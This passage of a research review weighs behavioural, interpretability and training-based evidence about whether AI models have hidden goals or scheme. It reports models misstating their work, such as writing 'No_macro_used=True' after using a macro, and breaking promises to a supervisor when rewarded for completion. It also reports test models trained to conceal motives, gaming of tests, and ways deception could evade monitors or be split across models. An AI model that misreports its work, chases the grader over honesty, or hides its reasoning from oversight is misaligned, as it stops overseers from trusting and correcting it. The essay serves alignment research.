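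Two of their cases show that such a tool can add evidence to a transcript, both against a model and in its favor. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. This could have been a careless mistake, but the NLA's descriptions of the activations referred to misleading a grader. In the other case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might look like deception. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. They referred to deception only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers saw no sign of a plan to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, also showed that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

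### Blind audits of a model with a hidden motive

These tools are easier to judge on a model whose hidden objective the experimenters know. Samuel Marks and colleagues created such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it.

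Access to the training data was crucial to the human teams' success, so their success is not straightforward evidence for reading activations. Researchers at Anthropic later replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was essentially a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

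Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders trained only on generic text. To win, the auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

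Searching the training data still worked very well when the agent had the right part of it. Agents that had only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and an NLA did not help them further. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to originate. A model that became misaligned by accident might have no such documents, which is the best reason to want a tool that works without them.

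A win rate of 15% also makes a clean result weak evidence that a model lacks the motive. If an audit misses the motive in 85% of models that have it, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.2, even if the audit never raises a false alarm. A positive finding could be much stronger evidence, especially if the auditor can then confirm it in the model's behavior.

### Comparisons that favor black-box tools

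An agent can also learn a lot by talking to a model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had implanted. In February 2026, before Anthropic published its work on NLAs, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger comparison, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess.

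An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Varied text openings for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
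| Making the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri audits | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model generated many inputs automatically. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Even where white-box tools helped, the best black-box tools did better. One target was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse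 autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools reached 15.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those false leads.

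*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior, a harder kind of question. Activation-based tools, including NLAs, did no better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no improvement. NLA descriptions often mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but in cases where the edit did change the behavior, they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

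This negative result matters for alignment because whether a system would act the same way if nobody were checking is also a question about a changed situation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a similar result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether an NLA's description could show that the mark had caused the error. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and better NLA designs did not help. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

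NLAs were more useful for revealing what a model was already representing. When a broken tool made a clerical task impossible and Qwen3-8B invented a result, descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". An auditor may learn more by asking whether a model represents something as false than by asking what it would do elsewhere.

### Could a clean reading rule out deception?

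The most prominent objection comes from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure in interpretability. Nanda once believed that a deceptive AI can fake its behavior but will find it much harder to fake its internal computations, so interpretability offers a path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives up this view and argues that its proponents hold black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

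Interpretability tools miss features, and researchers have no complete list to show how many. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would need to know how much of it they have to understand, and Nanda doesn't know whether 99% or 99.99% would be enough. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools fail. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that it's absent. In a summary of an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports the view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

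In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts it covered. A third comment warned that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its features, which the features' names don't capture, so a reconstruction could work well without anyone understanding why.

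NLAs have a similar weakness. An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. If signs of a hidden goal made up 1% of the variance, an NLA could omit them and lower its FVE by only 0.01. Bazzani and Mossing found that useful information can disappear in this way. As training continued, their NLAs reconstructed activations better but became worse at identifying a text's historical period and the methods used to solve math problems.

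Descriptions can also contain made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contained false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. An auditor can check claims about the input against the text, but can't check claims about the model's intentions this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm important findings by other means. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims near the end of training, though applying that reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

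Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI concluded in May 2026 that white-box methods were a "promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that interpretability is not yet good enough to replace the monitoring of written reasoning.

Nanda accepts much of this and still supports using interpretability tools, because they may fail in different circumstances from behavioral tests. Suppose a clean behavioral record has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a clean internal reading has a ratio of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the two together have a ratio of 3. The gain shrinks if models that are good at hiding from one method tend to be good at hiding from the other.

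The AuditBench results may also overstate how well black-box tools work. Another commenter on Nanda's post points out that companies put far more work into a commercial model's friendly persona than researchers put into a test model's. A commercial model's answers might therefore reveal less than a test model's, while its activations remain informative. AuditBench offers little support for this so far, since stronger training against confessing made white-box tools less effective too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the results may also favor white-box tools, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable set of internal representations. Implanted behaviors may therefore be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

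A further reply concerns more capable models. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, points out that black-box monitoring needs a trusted monitor capable enough to supervise the target. White-box tools can instead draw on the target's own representations, and an NLA goes further because it starts as a copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer could report honestly even if the model it was copied from would not, because training rewards it for capturing as much of the activation as possible. They also acknowledge that some information may be in a form that no verbalizer can express.

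Developers can use a tool continuously only if it takes little enough compute. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so running one on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Probes use little enough compute for routine monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added them to Gemini models in public use. Nanda sees probes as a good first layer of defense that can trigger a slower, more compute-intensive check when something looks wrong.

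The use of white-box monitors in production shows that they are practical, but detecting a hidden goal is harder than detecting a known kind of dangerous request. Developers can collect many labeled examples of dangerous requests, but their examples of hidden goals come mostly from models deliberately trained to have them, and a probe built on those examples may not recognize a goal that arose by accident.

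## The case for arguing from training

A goal that a model acquired by accident still came from its training. Advocates of training-based evidence therefore begin with the recipe. If they know what the developer rewarded and which solutions the learning process tends to find, they can estimate which goals a model is likely to have before anyone tests it. A rough way to write the inference is:

odds of goal A over goal B = (how much more easily training finds A) × (how much more strongly training rewards A)

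The second factor depends mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe an RL agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Both goals earned the same reward in training because running right was enough to reach the coin, so the first factor determined which goal the agent learned. Someone who looked only at the reward would have predicted the wrong one.

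If a developer changes the architecture but keeps the same tasks and graders, the rewards may stay the same. But the architecture affects what is easy to learn, so that may change.

### The argument from incentives

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) explores how Anthropic might argue that a model with sophisticated strategic abilities will not commit sabotage. (In Anthropic's safety policy, ASL-4 is a level for models with very dangerous capabilities.) One sketch analyzes incentives, based on the idea that a model is unlikely to become a saboteur if its training gave it no incentive to.

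To make this argument, a developer has to examine each stage of training. Training a model to predict the next word of a web page does little to reward planning for the distant future. The argument is harder to make for RL on long tasks. If some programming tasks let a model pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the code, training rewards cheating. The developer then has to show that such tasks are rare, or that a model that learns to cheat on them won't learn something worse, such as deceiving the people who check its work.

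Grosse warns that none of the three sketches fully rules out sabotage. The incentives argument has a gap even if every grader works perfectly and training gives the model no incentive to scheme. A model that behaves well because it is waiting for an opportunity earns the same reward as an aligned one, so it has no incentive to stop scheming. Whether such a model is likely depends on the first factor, what training finds easily.

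### Counting, simplicity and speed

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats that question in the most detail. Carlsmith uses "schemer" more narrowly than Shlegeris does, to mean a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the **counting argument**. A model that wanted to run as many chess simulations as possible would have a reason to do well in training, because developers modify models that do badly. So would a model with almost any other ambitious long-term goal. Far fewer goals would lead a model to do well because it wants what its developers want. If 1,000 goals produce schemers, 10 produce aligned models, and training is equally likely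 to instill each, a schemer is 100 times as likely as an aligned model.

The main reply is that training doesn't select models at random. The same counting argument would predict that neural networks almost never work, since far more settings of the weights fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, so counting alone can't justify odds of 100 to 1. This doesn't show which goals training tends to produce. Carlsmith thinks that without a good account of why training would be unlikely to produce schemers, the number of ways to become one deserves some weight.

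The counting argument also assumes that scheming works. In what Carlsmith calls the classic goal-guarding story, a model performs well so that training will leave its goals intact, and a model with those goals later gains enough power to make the effort worthwhile. If training keeps changing the model's goals however well it performs, scheming doesn't protect them.

According to the **simplicity argument**, learning favors solutions with short descriptions. A schemer can have any ambitious goal, including a very simple one, but an aligned model's goal has to match what people want, which is complicated. If each extra bit of description halved a goal's probability, a schemer's goal that was 10 bits shorter would be about 1,000 times as likely. Carlsmith finds this much less persuasive than the counting argument because the difference in length seems small. Any capable model has to understand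 what people want, if only to predict their behavior, so an aligned model may need little extra machinery to make that its goal.

Some experimental evidence supports a preference for simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a prediction that deep RL moves from simple, suboptimal policies to complex policies that get more reward, and finds this pattern in a small grid world. But in that experiment, training favored complex policies once they got more reward. The result falls far short of showing which of two equally rewarded goals a language model would acquire.

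The **speed argument**, by contrast, is that training that penalizes wasted computation should favor an aligned model over a schemer. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act, which an aligned model can skip. The usual reply is that this extra reasoning may be a tiny part of what a capable model does, particularly on long tasks, so the penalty could be too small to matter.

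A new architecture affects this argument more directly than the other two. In a model that reasons mostly in text, planning to deceive uses tokens and may be visible to a grader. A looped transformer could do some of this planning in extra passes through its layers. Whether training would still discourage it depends on how much those passes are penalized and whether the model has better uses for them.

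Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws a different conclusion from simplicity and speed. It argues that seeking reward is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning, because the model directly pursues what training selects for. If so, the most likely failure may be a model whose goal is a high score. Such a model would be misaligned, but it wouldn't necessarily have long-term plans to gain power.

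### Does human text produce a human-like character?

A language model starts RL after learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so RL is not the choice among all possible goals that the counting argument describes. Representing what sort of person is writing helps the model predict the next line of an argument or a letter. On an optimistic view, this gives the model a stock of human-like characters, and later training mostly selects one of them. If developers select a considerate and honest character, it should come with the rest of what people associate with those traits, including how to act in situations the developers never tested.

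*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a version of this mechanism. It defines a model's motivations as high-level features used to simulate personas, which sit between the input and the lower-level features that select words. RL can reinforce a motivation only if it appears in the model's attempts, so the grader can rarely reward a motivation that the pretrained model almost never adopts, even if that motivation would score well.

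Critics point out that human writing also contains liars, manipulators and stories about treacherous machines. OpenAI summarizes research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. This fits the idea that training selects whole characters, but it means a small mistake in training can select the wrong one.

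OpenAI researchers tried to use the same effect for good by training models with RL on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The trained models outperformed a baseline given the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are behavioral, though, so a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on the benchmarks.

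A further criticism is that human text now accounts for a smaller share of training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that RL on balance uses more compute than pretraining, with large runs spanning about a million environments (simulated settings for tasks). One model, Beam, was pretrained on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then trained with RL on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as many chip-weeks. Compute is a poor measure of influence on a model's character, since much of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts, but these figures make it harder to treat RL as a minor adjustment to a model shaped by human text.

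Those who expect early training to matter reply that RL builds on the dispositions a model already has. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, where a pattern that is common at the start of RL has more chances to earn reward and so becomes even more common. If so, a good character established before RL could survive a long run, but so could a bad one. The argument is also less reassuring if a strategy the character rarely uses earns much more reward.

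### How much a fact about the recipe can move an estimate

These disputes leave a lot of room for judgment, and people who weigh the same arguments end up with a probability rather than a firm answer. *How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be scheming. Greenblatt wanted to know how far that uncertainty would shrink by various future points, and therefore how much he should expect to change his mind.

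Arithmetic limits how far any one fact can move an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a developer is equally likely to use either of two recipes for a future system. The first uses a great deal of RL and lets the model do long stretches of reasoning internally, and they think it has a 40% chance of producing a schemer. The second relies more on human text and keeps difficult reasoning in writing, and they put its chance at 10%. Their overall estimate is the average, 25%. Once the developer announces the recipe, that estimate has to move to 40% or 10%.

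The estimate starts at odds of 3 to 1 against scheming. Learning that the developer used the second recipe raises the odds to 9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 3. Learning that the developer used the first recipe lowers them to 1.5 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. Both are useful evidence, but the developer can collect each only once. Training ten models by the second recipe doesn't provide ten independent reasons to trust them, because if the theory about the recipe is wrong, it is wrong for all ten.

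The numbers also depend entirely on judgments about what each training recipe does. Experiments can replace some of those judgments with measurements. The best evidence so far is about the prediction that RL teaches models to seek reward.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that pursues high scores and one that pursues what its developers want act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To try to tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. They call this dependence reward-seeking.

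The researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented memos, news articles and papers. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. One experiment used a harmless choice in Python code between list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways to build the same list. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents describing a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each set contained roughly 4,600 documents about the grader and as many about the users. The documents described only what the grader and users wanted, not what AI models did, so that the model couldn't imitate an example.

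The documents had to say that the grader and the users wanted different things. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might have guessed that users liked comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials.

Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses comprehensions and R₂ how often the second does. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

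gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader rather than the users. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive to changes when a model already does something nearly always or nearly never.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

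They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew as RL went on, though the increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, which suggests the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

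Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
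|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any documents, so the effect came from the model becoming much more honest when it learned that honesty would be rewarded, rather than from the documents about task completion making an honest model dishonest. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

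Models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward also sided with the grader more. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The effect went in the same direction in both models, but nobody could have predicted its size just from knowing that they had been trained to cheat.

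The o3 result is strong evidence that RL can produce reward-seeking, and it supports the theorists' prediction. It does not establish how reward-seeking the released o3 was, because the checkpoints lacked safety training. Reward-seeking also does not amount to scheming. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers models that want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measurements cannot distinguish between the two.

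### How an unrewarded trait spreads

A theory that could predict such changes from the training recipe would make arguments from training much stronger. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how a trait changes during training. The formula is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The paper treats a model's possible outputs as a population and each training update as a round of selection.

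Give every output a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1. The change in the average trait score is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the growth in an output's probability. It is positive if outputs with the trait became more common, even if the grader never rewarded the trait itself. The second term covers changes in the score of the same output. Suppose 40% of replies are flattering, and an update multiplies their total probability by 1.15 and that of the rest by 0.9. The share of flattering replies rises to 46%, so the covariance is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. Flattery may have become more common only because the flattering replies were also more accurate.

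The second term is zero for a trait that people can see in the text, because a flattering reply is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. When a trait is read from activations, training may change how the model represents the trait, so that the same reading no longer means the same thing. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their activation experiments by freezing the layers up to the one they measured.

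They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as it learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model.

The equation has no term for the architecture and would hold for any system that assigns probabilities to outputs. But researchers need the model from both before and after the update to calculate ω, so they can use the equation only to explain a change that has already happened. To forecast a change from the recipe, they would also need a theory of what determines ω.

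*Physics of RL* offers a toy version of such a theory for reward-seeking. In each environment, let p be the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, R its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on tricks suited to that environment:

expected reward = pR + (1 − p)L

If training adjusts the log-odds of p to increase expected reward, the log-odds grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L). For the same R − L, they grow about 250 times more slowly when p is 0.1% than when p is 50%. Meanwhile, the model is improving its tricks, so L rises. If L reaches R early enough, the log-odds stop growing and reward-seeking stays rare.

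Training in more environments can make reward-seeking dominant. If thinking about reward in one environment makes it more likely in others, the small increases add up, while tricks that work in only one environment have to be learned separately each time. In the toy model, a lower starting probability of reward-seeking raises the number of environments needed for it to become dominant, but enough environments can overcome even a very low starting probability. Pretraining may make bad motives rare, but the argument from human text depends on whether they are rare enough to stay rare through the variety of RL that follows.

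The post acknowledges that its model makes several simplifications, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds and assuming that the effects of different environments add together. One reader objected that arithmetic generalizes across environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore favor useful general skills as much as reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a more developed attempt. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it across several RL setups and models. So far, researchers have argued about these pressures mostly qualitatively, and measurements would give them a shared way to test their claims. If developers can identify which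 pressure causes a bad trait, they can change that part of training instead of training against the trait directly.

Such a framework could transfer between architectures better than a probe does. Researchers would still need to remeasure the pressures, because a new design might make different strategies easy to learn or generalize them more readily across tasks.

### Teachers, judges and changes after release

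Training arguments also depend on the developer knowing what the training data teaches, which is harder when other models supply the data. Lambert describes a recipe, used for DeepSeek V4 among others, in which developers train several specialist models and then use them to teach one final model. AI judges also supply many of the scores in RL.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a judge's scores can have the same effect. In one experiment, judges that differed in their attitudes toward sloths and lemurs scored a Llama model's answers on a task about numbers. Under one version of the reward, the student's own preference shifted in its judge's direction in all eight pairs of runs. The shift was small, and a preference between animals is harmless, but an auditor who read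 only the answers about numbers would have had little reason to expect it.

The teacher's trait may not be enough to predict the student's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers that favored red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. Students sometimes favored one of the related colors over the teacher's.

The training recipe may also no longer fully describe a model once people start using it. A model that updates its weights during use keeps training on data the developer did not choose. Even if the weights are fixed, the motives a model has at the start of deployment may not last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that copies can influence one another's motives through shared context and other channels. A model that starts out selfish and unambitious could become more coordinated and pursue longer-term goals.

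### Which changes would break the premises

| Premise | What it assumes | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives the model no incentive to acquire harmful goals | Graders notice cheating, and few tasks reward it | Far more RL, which adds tasks with flawed graders and favors strategies that work on all of them |
| The model has a human-like character | Human writing shapes the model's motives, and later training keeps them | Less human text, or so much RL that rare motives have time to spread |
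| Scheming costs more effort than it is worth | Extra planning uses up computation or text that training penalizes | Latent reasoning, if it makes hidden planning cheap |
| The goals that training produced are the goals the model has in use | Learning ends before release | Weight updates during use |
| The developer can tell from the data what the model will learn | Nothing important passes through data or scores that look harmless | Training data or scores produced by other AI systems |

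## The case for principles that hold for any design

A redesign can weaken evidence from behavior, internals and training, so some researchers conclude that findings about any particular design won't last. They would rather look for principles that apply to anything that learns or pursues goals, even if those principles take years to become useful.

### Preparing for a design that does not exist yet

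John Wentworth's *Look for Principles Which Will Carry Over to the Next Paradigm* (2022) uses a theorem from physics as its model. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether published a proof that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, total energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics and helped physicists work out what the new laws could look like.

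Wentworth expects AI to go through similar changes of paradigm, the basic framework in which a field works. Over the previous ten years, attention had moved from image classifiers to image generators, then to transformers and language models, so he thought the next paradigm was less than five years away. He compares this to his time at startups, which usually had about two years to show results but replaced most of their code within a year. The best use of the first year was often to learn things that would remain useful after the code was replaced, such as what users wanted.

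He does not try to guess the next paradigm directly, because knowing where the current framework fails does not narrow down the possible replacements enough. His work on abstraction uses probability and information theory, although he knows this framework is too narrow. One result is his Telephone Theorem: over a long enough distance, information either disappears completely or survives almost perfectly. He expects some version of this to hold even after researchers change what they mean by "information" and "distance".

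To recognize a principle that will last, Wentworth mostly advises trusting one's instincts, with simplicity and generality as the main signs. This advice is hard to apply even in hindsight. Wentworth says Chris Olah's interpretability team had to restart from "roughly square zero" when it moved from image networks to transformers, but a commenter replied that the team made fast progress because its ideas did transfer, including circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that do an identifiable job.

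Wentworth's forecast is also hard to score. Almost five years later, most leading models are still transformers, but RL takes up far more of their training and some may reason in loops. He had allowed for major shifts within transformer-based language models, which is closer to what happened than a wholesale replacement.

Adam Shimi compares alignment research to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or test drugs. He therefore describes the danger without mentioning how the AI works, and calls it "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimization here means pushing the world towards some set of states. It is unbounded if nobody knows how strong the push will become, and atomic if people can't interrupt it in practice. This description would fit a single AI that rapidly improves itself, but also an economy full of AI systems that nobody can stop because governments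 fail to coordinate. A safety plan designed for a single runaway AI could fail in the second case.

Shimi acknowledges that generality has a drawback. In programming, the more general a data type is, the fewer operations a programmer can use on it. Similarly, a researcher who assumes a neural network trained by gradient descent can study how the network might interfere with its own training, while one who assumes only "optimization" has much less to work with.

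### What work on mechanisms takes for granted

In *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* (2025), a series of essays, Matt Farr and colleagues at the research community Groundless argue that research on mechanisms, most clearly interpretability, relies on the assumptions that the structure of networks will stay much the same as they become more capable and that this structure will keep predicting how they behave.

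They use "substrate" to mean the layer beneath the one a researcher is studying, which the researcher can usually ignore. A weight is just a number until it has a place in an architecture, which in turn depends on software and hardware. Their scenarios change one or more of these layers.

| Scenario | What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffolding | Developers give the same model new tools, memory or a program that runs it repeatedly | Both: the system now extends beyond the model, and some abilities come from the combination |
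| New architecture designed by people | Developers switch to a design that works better but is harder to interpret | Structure stays fixed |
| New architecture designed by AI | AI systems change designs faster than people can study them | Both: the structure changes, and people understand too little of it to predict behavior |
| Self-modification | A system changes its own architecture or gives itself new tools | Structure stays fixed, even between one inspection and the next |
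| Deep deceptiveness | A model rearranges its internal representations in a way that evades scrutiny | Structure predicts behavior: the usual internal signs of deception no longer accompany it |
| Diffuse deceptiveness | Several models that each look safe cause harm together | Structure predicts behavior: no single model's internals show the problem |

Scaffolding can make a probe fail even if the weights don't change. Suppose researchers build a good probe for planning, and developers then put the model in a program that stores its plans in a file. Each time the model runs, it reads the next step from the file and carries it out. The probe may find little planning in the model's activations because much of the plan is in the file.

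Automated design can produce structures that mislead people. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to create a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit had no wired connection to the path from input to output, yet the circuit stopped working without them. They were affecting their neighbors electromagnetically, so they would have appeared to do nothing on a wiring diagram.

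Farr and colleagues draw on a scenario by Nate Soares to explain deep deceptiveness. Developers train an AI to stop any line of thought that starts to look deceptive. The AI then restates its problem in abstract terms, solves it, and translates the solution back, without having a thought that the training would block. The ability to restate problems is useful in itself, so developers would not want to remove it.

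In 2024, Jones and colleagues gave a small example of harm spread across models. They showed that an attacker could get vulnerable code by giving the difficult but harmless-looking parts of the job to a strong model with robust safety training, and the simple harmful parts to a weaker model.

Some of these scenarios are better supported than others. New scaffolding and new architectures are routine in AI development, while deep deceptiveness in Soares's sense remains mostly a thought experiment. Several of the scenarios would also weaken other kinds of evidence. Testing a model's behavior without its tools provides little evidence of how it behaves with them, and a system that rewrites itself may no longer have the goals its training produced. Farr and colleagues suspect that similar arguments apply to other alignment work based on current systems.

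### Natural latents

Wentworth's research program starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds in the same world tend to form many of the same concepts. Some informal evidence supports it. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concept before they hear the word, and different neural networks often seem to learn similar representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which different minds must form the same concepts.

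Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about some observations but may explain them differently. Each explanation uses latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers but doesn't observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses.

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable Λ is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions:

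- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

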